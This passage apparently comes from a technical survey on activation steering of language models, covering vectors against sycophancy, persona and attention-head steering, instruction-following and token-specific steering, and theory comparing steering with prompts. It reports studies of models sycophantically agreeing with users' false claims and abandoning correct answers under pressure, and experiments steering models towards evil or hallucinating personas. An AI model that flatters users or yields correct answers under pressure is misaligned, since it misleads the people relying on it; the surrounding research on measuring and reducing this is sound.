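If a question has two options, disagreeing with a wrong user means choosing the correct answer. The log-odds of the correct answer are then k + t when the user backs it and k − t when the user backs the other one, so t is also the amount by which the user's opinion moves the log-odds. A shift of −2 brings t to zero, and the model gives the correct answer 73% of the time whichever side the user takes. A shift of −4 brings t to −2, so the model depends on the user's opinion as much as before, but that opinion now moves it towards the opposite answer.

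Adding the same steering vector in every conversation can therefore make the model's answer independent of the user's belief, provided that the model has already computed which option the user favours. This condition is needed because the same vector must make "A" less likely when the user favours "A", and "B" less likely when the user favours "B".

The same s must also work for every prompt. If k is 1 throughout, a casual remark with t = 1 needs a shift between −2 and 0, while angry insistence with t = 4 needs a shift between −5 and −3, so no constant works for both. For one s to work on prompts with equal k, their values of t must all lie within 2k of one another. A constant shift also never changes k, so if the model's knowledge of the answer is weak, say k = 0.1, the margin almost disappears and even the best shift leaves the model right only 52% of the time.

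### Agreement with users who are right

Steering against sycophancy can make a model too contrary. In informal experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat in 2023, adding a sycophancy vector at some layers got the model to accept that 2 + 2 = 5, while subtracting one occasionally caused factual errors because the model disagreed too much. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that a model steered against sycophancy avoided affirming an elementary mathematical truth.

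Tests that include only mistaken users can't distinguish less agreement from less dependence on what the user believes. Nguyen and colleagues reduced sycophancy in all 30 combinations of model and prompt layout they tried, from 96% to 25% in the best case. But every expert in their prompts was wrong, so a vector that made the model avoid whichever option the expert named would have done just as well.

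*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user said in one conversation that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round, or in one that cats are better than dogs and in another the reverse. On seven topics, nearly all of them matters of taste, the model usually agreed with both sides. Buchan then steered the model with the difference in means between disagreeing and agreeing replies.

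Steering cut agreement on those seven topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It cut agreement with correct statements of well-established facts by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. When the results were grouped by category, the drop for facts was 20%, and a separate sweep over steering strengths left agreement with them at 72%. The vector suppressed agreement with true statements, but much less than it suppressed sycophantic agreement.

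Agreement fell by about 5 in log-odds on the seven topics, where the model had no firm answer of its own, and by about 2 on the facts. These figures are rough because they come from averages over several topics, but they are evidence against the assumption that a constant vector produces a constant shift. The later layers can produce such differences, and here the difference benefited the user.

However, there was almost no factual sycophancy to remove. The unsteered model agreed with false statements of fact less than 6% of the time and with true ones 96% of the time, which implies a t of about 0.2 and a k of about 2.9. The best shift on these questions was close to zero, so steering could only do harm.

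Buchan's other prompts show how much t can vary. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to reply as a friend in casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering, a change of more than 5 in log-odds. A vector tuned on the friendly prompt and left on would then be correcting a tendency that was no longer there. At half the main strength, the vector reduced agreement with true facts from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt. The loss under the friendly prompt was only 3%, and Buchan suggests that the friendly context protects factual agreement. This contrast is uncertain, because the sweep over strengths showed a larger loss under the friendly prompt at the same strength.

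Sycophantic and factual agreement differed in the model's activations. Buchan compared the main directions of variation in each and found much less overlap between the two sets than between random halves of the same data. But the steering vector, a difference in means, projected almost equally onto both sets, so it didn't use the information in the activations that a selective edit would require.

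*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) looked for separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, and reports that steering along the sycophantic direction left genuine agreement almost unchanged. Before steering, though, the models agreed with 49.8% of users' false claims and only 6.2% of their true ones on a set of commonly misunderstood questions. Genuine agreement therefore had little room to fall, which may explain part of the apparent selectivity.

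### Persona vectors against sycophancy

A vector can reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't made from examples of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took ready-made vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge, from a public library. Each is the difference between a model's activations when it plays that role and when it plays its usual assistant role. They compared these with a CAA vector made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

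Their test used 300 philosophical questions. For each one, the user stated a view and the model chose between two answers. They showed each question in both answer orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. They added each vector at every token position in one middle layer and tuned its strength on a separate set of questions, although some test questions had also appeared in another run's tuning set.

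Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B chose it 84% of the time. The table gives the change in the average log-odds of the user's answer and, in brackets, the change in the percentage of questions on which the model chose it.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
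| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of CAA's reduction in log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Some of the reduction in Qwen had little to do with the vector's direction, since random vectors at CAA's strength lowered the log-odds by 1.10 on average, more than half of CAA's effect. The two measures also diverged for the Judge vector, which lowered Qwen's log-odds nearly as much as the Skeptic vector did but changed far fewer answers.

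The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, so steering along several different directions can reduce a model's tendency to agree. However, a role's name was an unreliable guide to its effect. Agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from them reduced it.

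Philosophical questions like these have no agreed answers, so the benchmark measures deference but can't show whether the model still accepts true claims. Kelkar and colleagues tested that separately on Qwen, using eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic, Judge or CAA vector, the model gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it did so in 13, and the other three were unclear.

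This corrects an earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate*, which said that role vectors, unlike CAA, maintained accuracy when the user was correct. The original scoring searched for keywords and counted CAA as correct in only 9 of the 16 cases. For instance, it marked a reply that explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. When an AI reviewer checked the saved replies for the correct fact, CAA's apparent disadvantage disappeared.

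The corrected result doesn't establish that any of these vectors is safe for users who are right. Even if steering made a model reject 30% of true claims, the model would still accept all eight in the test about 6% of the time. The claims were also easy. The unsteered model rejected all the false ones, so k was probably large, and when k is large, even a badly chosen shift can pass the test.

### Steering selected attention heads

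*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* tests whether the attention heads that carry the user's opinion are also the best place to steer. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B answered questions from TruthfulQA, and the user then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" A linear classifier trained on each head's output predicted whether the model would abandon a correct answer. Steering shifted the outputs of the most predictive heads away from the directions their classifiers had learned.

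The paper compares this with a system prompt asking for truthfulness, random vectors, and steering the feed-forward networks (MLPs) or the residual stream. It reports how often the models abandoned right answers. The columns headed "corrected" show how often wrong answers became right, inferred from the paper's accuracy figures for the first and second answers. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Gemma: right answers abandoned | Gemma: wrong answers corrected | Llama: right answers abandoned | Llama: wrong answers corrected |
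|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 24 | 51.7 | 25 |
| System prompt | 40.7 | 29 | 37.5 | 28 |
| Random vector in heads | 45.1 | 30 | 42.7 | 17 |
| MLPs | 43.9 | 23 | 44.4 | 21 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 34 | 44.2 | 21 |
| Selected heads | 34.4 | 39 | 25.0 | 22 |

In Llama, steering the heads halved how often the model abandoned right answers but hardly changed how often it corrected wrong ones. A vector that only made the model less likely to change its answers should have reduced both. This is some of the best evidence that steering can do more than suppress agreement, although the correction rate is based on about 80 questions, so a moderate drop could have gone undetected.

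The Gemma result is much less certain, because the improvement could easily be chance. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If so, abandoned answers fell from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90.

The vectors transferred only partly to other datasets. On MMLU, the rate of abandoned answers fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. The system prompt did slightly better in Llama, at 58.3%. On ARC, a set of science questions, the rate fell only from 52.4% to 51.5% in Gemma, but from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama.

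Classifiers on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at their best layer, but steering there had almost no effect. Buchan's vector had a similar problem, and Buchan suggests that the signals of individual heads may be diluted when the residual stream adds them up. If so, steering heads should separate sycophantic from genuine agreement better than steering the stream. The Llama result is consistent with this, but nobody has yet run Buchan's test on these heads.

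### Ignoring pressure without ignoring evidence

A user who objects may also offer a reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model that gives up a right answer under pressure alone and one that corrects a wrong answer when given evidence. An ideal intervention would reduce the first kind of change and preserve the second.

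In four models, the directions for the two kinds of change were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84 depending on the model and dataset. The neurons and heads that contributed most to each direction also overlapped heavily. Some of this similarity comes from the method. Each direction is the difference in activations between a conversation with a second user message and one without, so anything that a second message changes regardless of its content appears in both.

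Ma and colleagues then removed from each direction its component along the other:

v_y⊥ = v_y − ((v_y · v_u) / ‖v_u‖²) v_u

Here v_y is the direction for yielding to pressure and v_u is the direction for updating on evidence. They adjusted v_u in the same way. They called a setting selective if it increased updating without increasing yielding, both when the evidence came as a reference note and when the user stated it. Before the adjustment, 5 of 36 settings were selective, and afterwards 10 were.

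These counts make the test look more precise than it was. It had only 120 questions, so a gain of 1.5 points in updating was a single question in Llama 3.1 8B. The best setting for that model reduced yielding by 9.4 points, or five questions, and raised updating by three questions with one kind of evidence and by one question with the other.

Training can cause the same trade-off as adding vectors. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, yielding to pressure fell by 33 points, but updating on evidence fell by about 50 points.

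Shapira and colleagues found a similar link across models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source and revising the answer was warranted, they adopted it in 27% and 98% of cases. System prompts and steering that reduced deference to users also reduced deference to reliable sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two smaller open ones.

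Activation steering did poorly in these tests. In 22 of 24 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate at which users changed the model's answer fell by less than 6 percentage points or not at all. In the two exceptions, the user told Llama that they wanted a particular answer. Steering also reduced Llama's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 62% to 22% and raised the rate at which it reversed its moral judgements under pressure from 33% to 66%. Qwen's results worsened much less.

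Setting 1,000 selected weights to zero worked better, reducing Llama's rate of changed answers from 57% to 38% with little loss on general tests. But it also made the model less responsive to good information. The effect of a user's false claim on the log-odds of the answer fell from 5.6 to 3.6, while the effect of a reliable source's true claim fell further, from 6.1 to 2.9.

### Telling disagreement from independence

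Separating the two explanations requires asking each question three times: once with no opinion, once with a user who is right and once with a user who is wrong. If L_right and L_wrong are the log-odds of agreeing with the two users, then

t = (L_right + L_wrong) / 2 and k = (L_right − L_wrong) / 2

Steering that makes the model more independent brings t close to zero without lowering k. Researchers need to report t for each question, because an average of zero could come from a model that defers on half the questions and contradicts the user on the rest. An agreement rate near 50% is also ambiguous, because a model that always chooses A scores 50% in a test with balanced answer orders. This matters for a model as biased towards A as Gemma.

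| Measurement | If the model only disagrees more | If it depends less on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong users | Falls | Falls |
| Agreement with right users | Can fall below accuracy with no opinion | Approaches accuracy with no opinion |
| Accuracy with right users minus accuracy with wrong users | Shrinks, then becomes negative | Approaches zero |

Reducing sycophancy should make the model agree somewhat less often with users who are right, because some of that agreement was deference. In the worked example, the rate falls from 95% to 73% at the ideal shift. The model's accuracy when the user gives no opinion is therefore a better standard than its agreement rate before steering. Questions the model is unsure about make a harder test than obvious truths, and adding evidence to some of the user's messages would show whether the steered model simply ignores what the user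 says.

If no constant shift passes such a test, the push has to vary with the conversation. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes such a system, which learns a direction for each selected head and trains detectors for false claims and for pressure. A pressure detector could match the strength of the push to t, but it doesn't detect whether the user is right. A false-claim detector could do that, but only to the extent that the model's activations already contain the answer.

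## Instruction following: when each token needs a different push

A push against sycophancy may have to vary from one conversation to the next, but a push towards following a format instruction may have to vary within a single reply. If a user asks for the whole reply in quotation marks, the model has to add a quotation mark at the start and end and write normally in between. As an invented example, suppose that without this instruction a model gives a quotation mark a probability of 1% as the first token and 0.01% at each later token. Adding 7 to the log-odds at every token raises the first probability to 92%, but it also raises the later ones to about 10%, which would add about 20 stray quotation marks to a reply of 200 tokens. Pushing only at the first and last tokens would avoid this.

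### Vectors for single instructions

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, made a separate vector for each instruction. They ran a model on requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON, and averaged the differences at the last token of the input. They scaled the result to length one, giving a direction u, and at every position in one layer they added

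c u, with c = z̄ − h·u

where h is the current activation and z̄ is the average of h·u on requests that contain the instruction. The strength differs from token to token, but only so as to bring every token to the same level. With a target of 5, a token at 1 gets a push of 4 and a token at 4 gets a push of 1.

The test used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check. When the prompt did not mention the format instruction, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30% in four models. When the prompt included it, the unsteered models already complied 60 to 90% of the time, and steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four.

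The vector for the instruction to end with a particular sentence had little effect, probably because the sentence differs from request to request and averaging over requests removes it. Vectors for "do not use this word" made the banned word more likely, as if the average had kept the word and lost the "not". Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by subtracting a vector for including the word, but that method needs a new vector for each word.

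Length was easier to control. As the strength of a brevity vector rose from 0 to 40, one film plot shrank from 15 sentences to one. The vector also helped a model keep to limits of one to five sentences when the prompt stated them. In that case the prompt gave the number, and the vector only had to push towards short replies.

A general push towards compliance doesn't seem to be enough. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) tested steering on IFEval with a direction associated with expressing the values a prompt asks for. Accuracy fell from 30% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B and rose by at most two points in Qwen 2.5 7B.

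### What a prompt does at each token

Prompts usually control format better than steering vectors do, so it is worth knowing what a prompt does to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this as follows:

1. Add a steering instruction to the prompt and let the model write a reply.
2. Run the model on the prompt with the instruction, followed by that reply, and record the activation at each reply token.
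3. Run it on the original prompt followed by the same reply, and record the activations again.
4. Subtract the second set from the first.

At reply token i this gives

Δᵢ = h(with instruction)ᵢ − h(without instruction)ᵢ

The reply is identical in both runs, so Δᵢ is the instruction's contribution at token i. Adding Δᵢ to the unprompted activation at each reply token would reproduce the prompted activations at that layer exactly. A prompt is therefore equivalent to activation steering with a different vector at every token.

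Heyman and Vandeputte set out two assumptions under which these vectors reduce to a single one:

- **One direction:** Δᵢ = cᵢ z for every token, where z is a fixed vector and cᵢ is a number.
- **Equal size:** ‖Δᵢ‖ is the same for every token.

If both hold, and the cᵢ have the same sign, every token gets the same push and the prompt amounts to uniform steering.

The equal-size assumption clearly fails. At layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, prompts that asked for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some reply tokens and hardly at all at others. The changes were similarly uneven for other traits and models. The strong changes tended to fall on sentence markers and on branching points, where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery. For example, after a clause that restates the user's opinion, the model might continue with "and" or "but", whereas in the middle of a stock phrase it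 has few likely continuations. So sycophancy seems to depend heavily on a few tokens, even though it looks like a general attitude.

### Reading the strength from the activation

Heyman and Vandeputte kept the one-direction assumption and replaced equal size with a weaker condition, that the size of the push can be worked out from the activation at that token before steering. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), adds

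α λ(hᵢ) z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here w, b and z are trained separately for each behaviour, and α sets the overall strength. The small probe λ returns zero whenever w·h + b is negative, so the method can leave many tokens unsteered.

The design resembles attention to a missing instruction. When the instruction is in the prompt, how much information a reply token takes from it depends on the token's query and the instruction's keys. Without the instruction, λ stands in for the attention weight and z for the value. The addition can therefore vary between reading positions, whereas uniform steering in a single attention head gives them all the same addition. But like a feedback controller, the probe can respond to a relation between tokens only if attention has already encoded that relation in the activation it reads.

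One version steers a single layer. Another steers every layer in turn, so that each probe reads activations that the earlier layers' pushes have already changed. Heyman and Vandeputte trained both versions in two ways:

- **Matching activations:** minimise the squared distance between the steered activations and the prompted ones, in the steered layer and all later layers.
- **Matching outputs:** maximise the probability of the prompted reply, whatever happens to the activations along the way.

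On the persona and format tests, they trained on replies in which the prompt had worked, and mostly discarded incoherent ones, so steering could become more reliable than the prompt it imitated. They also trained uniform vectors with both objectives, which makes it possible to separate the benefit of training from the benefit of varying the strength.

### Persona traits

The persona test used three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and the same kind of data used for persona vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its replies were as coherent as those from prompting, then compared trait scores out of 100. All the trained methods in the table matched activations.

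| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, one layer, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Uniform, one layer, trained | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Uniform, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In Llama 3.2 3B, the score rose from 28.9 with the usual vector to 66.8 with token-specific strength. About three quarters of that gain came from training a uniform vector, so most of it isn't evidence for treating tokens differently. Varying the strength added 9 points in that model, 25 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12 in Qwen. Steering all layers added more than varying the strength in two of the three models, and once every layer was steered, varying the strength made little difference.

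The comparison also depends on how much coherence is required. When Heyman and Vandeputte let coherence drop to 80 out of 100, the trained uniform vector in one layer of Llama 3.2 3B scored 79.3 and the token-specific version scored 91.1. Uniform steering could produce the traits, but it made the text less coherent than token-specific steering did.

Uniform pushes at all layers do surprisingly well, given how unevenly prompts push. To investigate this, Heyman and Vandeputte divided the distance between steered and prompted activations by the size of the prompt's own effect. A score of 0 means that steering matches the prompt perfectly, and 1 means that it gets no closer to the prompted activations than doing nothing. Uniform steering in one layer scored above 1 at that layer but below 1 in later layers, where its effect also began to resemble the prompt's uneven pattern. They suggest that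 the later layers partly redistribute the push to the appropriate tokens.

Feed-forward networks can turn a fixed shift into one that affects tokens differently, and training the vectors for all layers together can find ones that use this effect. These vectors need not reproduce the prompt's own mechanism at each layer. The uniform and token-specific methods both came close to the prompted activations, but their vectors at any given layer pointed in quite different directions.

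The trait scores measure how strongly each trait appears. This test does not measure whether steering changes how the model treats users who are right and users who are wrong.

### Format instructions

On IFEval, Heyman and Vandeputte steered models to follow 12 types of format instruction and to reply in 14 languages, without giving the steered models the instructions. The table gives the percentage of replies that complied. The second row shows Stolfo and colleagues' method, rerun with their code. The trained methods were trained to match outputs, which usually worked better here.

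| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Difference in means, fixed target level | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Uniform, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Uniform, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Token-specific, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
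| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Varying the steering strength matters much more for instruction following than for personas. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, it raised compliance from 13.4% to 66.1%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to uniform steering, though. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed α at 1 in this test instead of tuning it. Gemma 2 9B's coherence was 96.7 with the uniform vector and 96.6 without steering, so the steering was probably very weak, and stronger steering might have had more effect.

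Training can produce a weak vector when only a few tokens need a push. Suppose a prompt pushes a fraction f of the tokens by a distance L along z and leaves the rest alone. The constant push with the smallest squared error at that layer is fL, and it removes only a fraction f of the error. If one token in ten needs the push, the best constant push is a tenth as strong as those tokens need, and 90% of the error remains. Training to match outputs has no such formula, but it also penalises a vector that disrupts the many tokens that need no push.

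Mistral 7B is the main exception. Uniform steering at all layers produced 69.2% compliance, compared with 61.8% when the instruction was in the prompt, with almost the same coherence (81.1 and 81.5). Uniform steering also beat token-specific steering. Mistral was the worst of the four models at following written instructions, so prompting was easier to beat, but the result shows that a format instruction doesn't always require a push that varies by token.

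The one-direction assumption fails for several types of instruction. Training to match activations barely reduced the error on these, even though the probe could set a different strength at each token. Scaling one vector cannot reproduce changes that point in different directions. If two tokens need perpendicular pushes of equal size, the best single direction captures only half of the squared change. A request for JSON could plausibly need one kind of change at an opening brace and another at a comma.

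Matching outputs partly avoids the problem because the steered model only has to write the right reply. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, matching outputs reached 66.1%, compared with 47.5% for matching activations. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest using several directions instead of one.

There is also a confound. Five of the 12 format types take an argument:

- the number of sections
- the number of bullet points
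- the number of highlighted passages
- the number of words in capitals
- the exact closing sentence

Steering a model towards "a certain number of sections" doesn't specify whether the user wanted two or three. With these five types of instruction excluded, token-specific steering at all layers beat prompting in three of the four models, for example by 78.8% to 67.6% in Phi-3 Mini. In Gemma 2 9B, prompting still did better, but its lead shrank from 13.8 points to 7.3.

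Leaving out the five types makes the test fairer to a method that learns one vector per type, but it also removes the benchmark's clearest cross-token cases. In these cases, the right reply depends on a number or phrase elsewhere in the text, so an intervention that doesn't use it cannot handle them, however well it chooses which tokens to steer.

### Steering on top of the instruction

If the instruction stays in the prompt, the model can read the argument for itself. Heyman and Vandeputte tried nine steering methods in four models this way, and steering plus prompting beat prompting alone in 35 of the 36 combinations. Token-specific steering in one layer gave these results:

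| Model | Compliance, prompt alone | With steering | Coherence, prompt alone | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 89.8 | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the uniform vector reached only 13.4% compliance without the instruction, but it still raised compliance from 85.7% to 91.5% when the instruction was present. In three of the four models, the uniform vector shifted the log-odds of average compliance more with the instruction than without it. This suggests that the vector partly strengthened the model's response to the written instruction rather than only supplying the format, although averages over many instruction types are a rough guide.

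Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, strengthen the response to the text directly. They multiply the stored keys of the instruction's tokens by a factor a greater than 1, which adds

(a − 1) qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

to the attention score of instruction token j. The addition depends on the query of the reading token i, so different reply tokens get different pushes without any trained probe. Uniform steering leaves exactly this match between query and key unchanged in a single head.

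To avoid steering too strongly, Kang and Kim compare the steered and unsteered predictions at each step. They accept the steered model's top token only if the unsteered model gave it nearly as high a probability as its own top token. Otherwise they halve the number of steered layers and try again. The share of IFEval prompts with every instruction followed rose from 73.5% to 78.8%.

The check seems to matter. On maths problems with a format rule, Kang and Kim's method raised format compliance from 79.2% to 99.1% and correct answers from 82.7% to 86.9%. SpotLight, which holds attention to the instruction at a target level, reached 98.8% compliance, but correct answers fell to 38.0%. Putting worked examples in the prompt did as well as Kang and Kim's method, with 98.9% compliance and 87.1% correct answers.

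### A wider test, and a disagreement about side effects

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested their method on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts for a model to work into its replies. The score, from 0 to 2, combines how well a reply expresses the concept, its fluency and its relevance to the request. Token-specific steering at all layers scored 0.871 in Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 in Gemma 2 9B. Prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075, and uniform steering at all layers scored 0.783 and 1.053. In a single layer of the 9B model, varying the strength by token brought no gain when both steering methods matched activations.

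Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which compared 23 methods, including both versions of PSR, on the same two models. They plotted concept expression against a composite measure of side effects. No activation steering method expressed the concepts better than prompting without greater side effects. Token-specific steering at all layers of Gemma 2 9B raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised degradation of 0.12.

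Both results can be right. In the AxBench score, stronger expression can make up for lost relevance, and in Gemma 2 2B relevance was 1.43 under token-specific steering and 1.76 under prompting. Yang and colleagues counted side effects separately and also tested knowledge, mathematics, social bias and safety, which AxBench does not cover. PSR may be the better tool for someone who needs a particular concept expressed strongly, but so far it has not improved on prompting without drawbacks.

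### Steering a limited number of tokens

If a prompt affects the model mainly at a few tokens, perhaps steering can skip the rest. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest version of this in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, choosing at random whether to steer each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Inducing fear or sadness required steering 70% of tokens to get about three quarters of the full effect. The best steering strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell.

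A follow-up asked which tokens to choose. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, gave every method the same vector, strength and budget, where the budget is the share of tokens it may steer. One of their two methods steers the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the target behaviour. The other also keeps a memory, and steers token t with probability

pₜ = p₀ + κ₁eₜ + κ₂ēₜ

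limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here eₜ is how far the current activation falls short of a target alignment, and ēₜ is a running average of that shortfall over roughly the last five tokens. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much each counts, and p₀ keeps spending within the budget. A passage that drifts away from the target therefore gets more steering than one that dips briefly.

When steering the fewest tokens, both methods shifted behaviour two to three times as much as steering tokens chosen at random or tokens where the model was uncertain. By steering about half the tokens, the method with memory achieved 89 to 92% of the full effect on fear and sadness.

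Text quality also dropped less. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B against toxicity while it answered ordinary requests, perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when they steered every token. When they steered half the tokens, it was 30.2 if the tokens were selected at random and 23.9 if they were selected by the method with memory.

In a separate test at the same budget, steering with a constant probability reduced toxicity by 0.12. Steering based only on the current token's activation reduced it by 0.21, and adding the memory reduced it by 0.24. Most of the improvement over constant-probability steering therefore came from using the current activation.

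These methods push where the text is furthest from the target, whereas PSR learns to push where a prompt would. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also corrects only misaligned tokens, and one of its methods makes the correction proportional to how misaligned they are. This difference from PSR could matter for instructions. Many tokens can make a reply sound less toxic or more fearful, so missing some does little harm. But a random draw with a 50% budget would miss the token for an opening quotation mark half the time. Eshraghi and colleagues did not steer towards instructions; they used ordinary requests only to check that the replies stayed helpful. Their memory also records alignment along one fixed direction, not what the user asked for.

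The smallest budget is a single token, and Zhu and Zhu examine when steering one can match the effect of an added prompt.

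## Intervening once: one steered token or an edited KV cache

A prompt enters the model once, and every later token can attend to it through the KV cache. Most steering methods keep adding a vector while the model generates its reply. If a single early edit could work as well, it should cause less damage, because the model would generate the rest of its reply without further intervention. But the edit's effect might fade, or later tokens might not attend to it the way they would to a prompt.

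### When a steered token can replace a prompt token

Zhu and Zhu compare two ways of influencing a single attention head. The first appends a prompt token p to a text whose last token is n. The second instead adds a vector r to the activation of n. They ask when the head gives the same output either way at a later position with query q.

Let wₙ = exp(q·kₙ/√d) be the weight of token n before the softmax divides by the total, and let wₚ be the same quantity for the prompt token. The outputs match if the steered token has the combined weight of both tokens and the weighted average of their values:

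w′ₙ = wₙ + wₚ

v′ₙ = (wₙvₙ + wₚvₚ) / (wₙ + wₚ)

A vector that achieves both is

r = s(hₚ − hₙ) + cz, with s = wₚ / (wₙ + wₚ)

The first part moves the value of token n the right fraction of the way towards that of the prompt token. The second part corrects the weight using a direction z that changes the attention score (q·W_K z ≠ 0) but not the value (W_V z = 0), and c is the amount that makes the score rise by ln((wₙ + wₚ)/wₙ) in total. Such a direction usually exists because a head reduces thousands of entries to about a hundred when it computes a value, and so discards most directions.

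For example, if wₙ is 1 and wₚ is 3, the steered token needs a weight of 4, so its score has to rise by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Its value has to be ¼vₙ + ¾vₚ.

However, each token of the reply has its own query, and this r guarantees an exact match for only one of them. Zhu and Zhu show that the match also holds for a new query q′ if q′ − q is perpendicular to both kₚ − kₙ and W_K r. In a head with 128-entry queries, the query can therefore change in at least 126 dimensions without affecting the match. For other changes, the error is at most proportional to the distance from q′ to the nearest matching query.

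The excluded directions matter because kₚ − kₙ lets a query favour the prompt token over token n. Suppose a later token attends little to the prompt, so that wₚ falls from 3 to 1/3 while wₙ stays at 1. With a real prompt token, the average value of the pair is now only a quarter vₚ. The steered token's value is still three quarters vₚ, because steering has mixed the two contents into one value and the later token can't separate them.

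Longer prompts and more steered tokens make the match harder to keep. All the tokens involved must keep their weights relative to one another, so each extra token can add a direction in which the query must not change. Adding the same vector at more positions adds these constraints without giving any more freedom to meet them. With m prompt tokens and k steered tokens, there can be up to m + k constrained directions. A 20-token prompt and 30 steered tokens could leave only 78 of the 128 dimensions free. Once m + k reaches 128, the theorem may guarantee a match only for the original query.

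Measurements in OLMo 3 7B are consistent with the theorems, even though the model has normalisation and positional encoding, which the theorems leave out. Zhu and Zhu fitted a vector to match a prompted output at one query and then changed the query. The error started near zero and grew with distance from the matching set. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens.

None of this makes steering and prompting equivalent for a whole model. The theorems hold the query and all the other activations fixed, but a real edit changes both in later layers. All the heads in a layer also receive the same r, and Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each head has a suitable vector but no single vector suits both. The theorems are compatible with the proof by Mishra and colleagues that uniformly steered activations almost never coincide with activations a prompt could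 produce, because the theorems only require a head's output to match.

The matching vector also depends on the prompt and the text, so it isn't a ready-made steering vector. Zhu and Zhu describe it as highly correlated with the usual difference-in-means vector for safety, but in their appendix they claim only partial alignment. Their experiments on behaviour use difference-in-means vectors, so the theorems motivate those experiments but don't predict their results.

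### Trading positions for strength

Suppose that steering adds λr at a set of positions S. To have the same effect on a later token by steering only position j, the strength has to be about

β* = λ (Σᵢ wᵢ) / wⱼ

where the sum runs over the positions in S. The reason is that a head passes on each added value in proportion to the attention its position receives. If two positions receive 1/4 and 3/4 of the attention, steering both adds λW_V r to the output. Steering only the first requires β = 4λ, since a quarter of 4λ is λ. Steering only the second requires 4λ/3.

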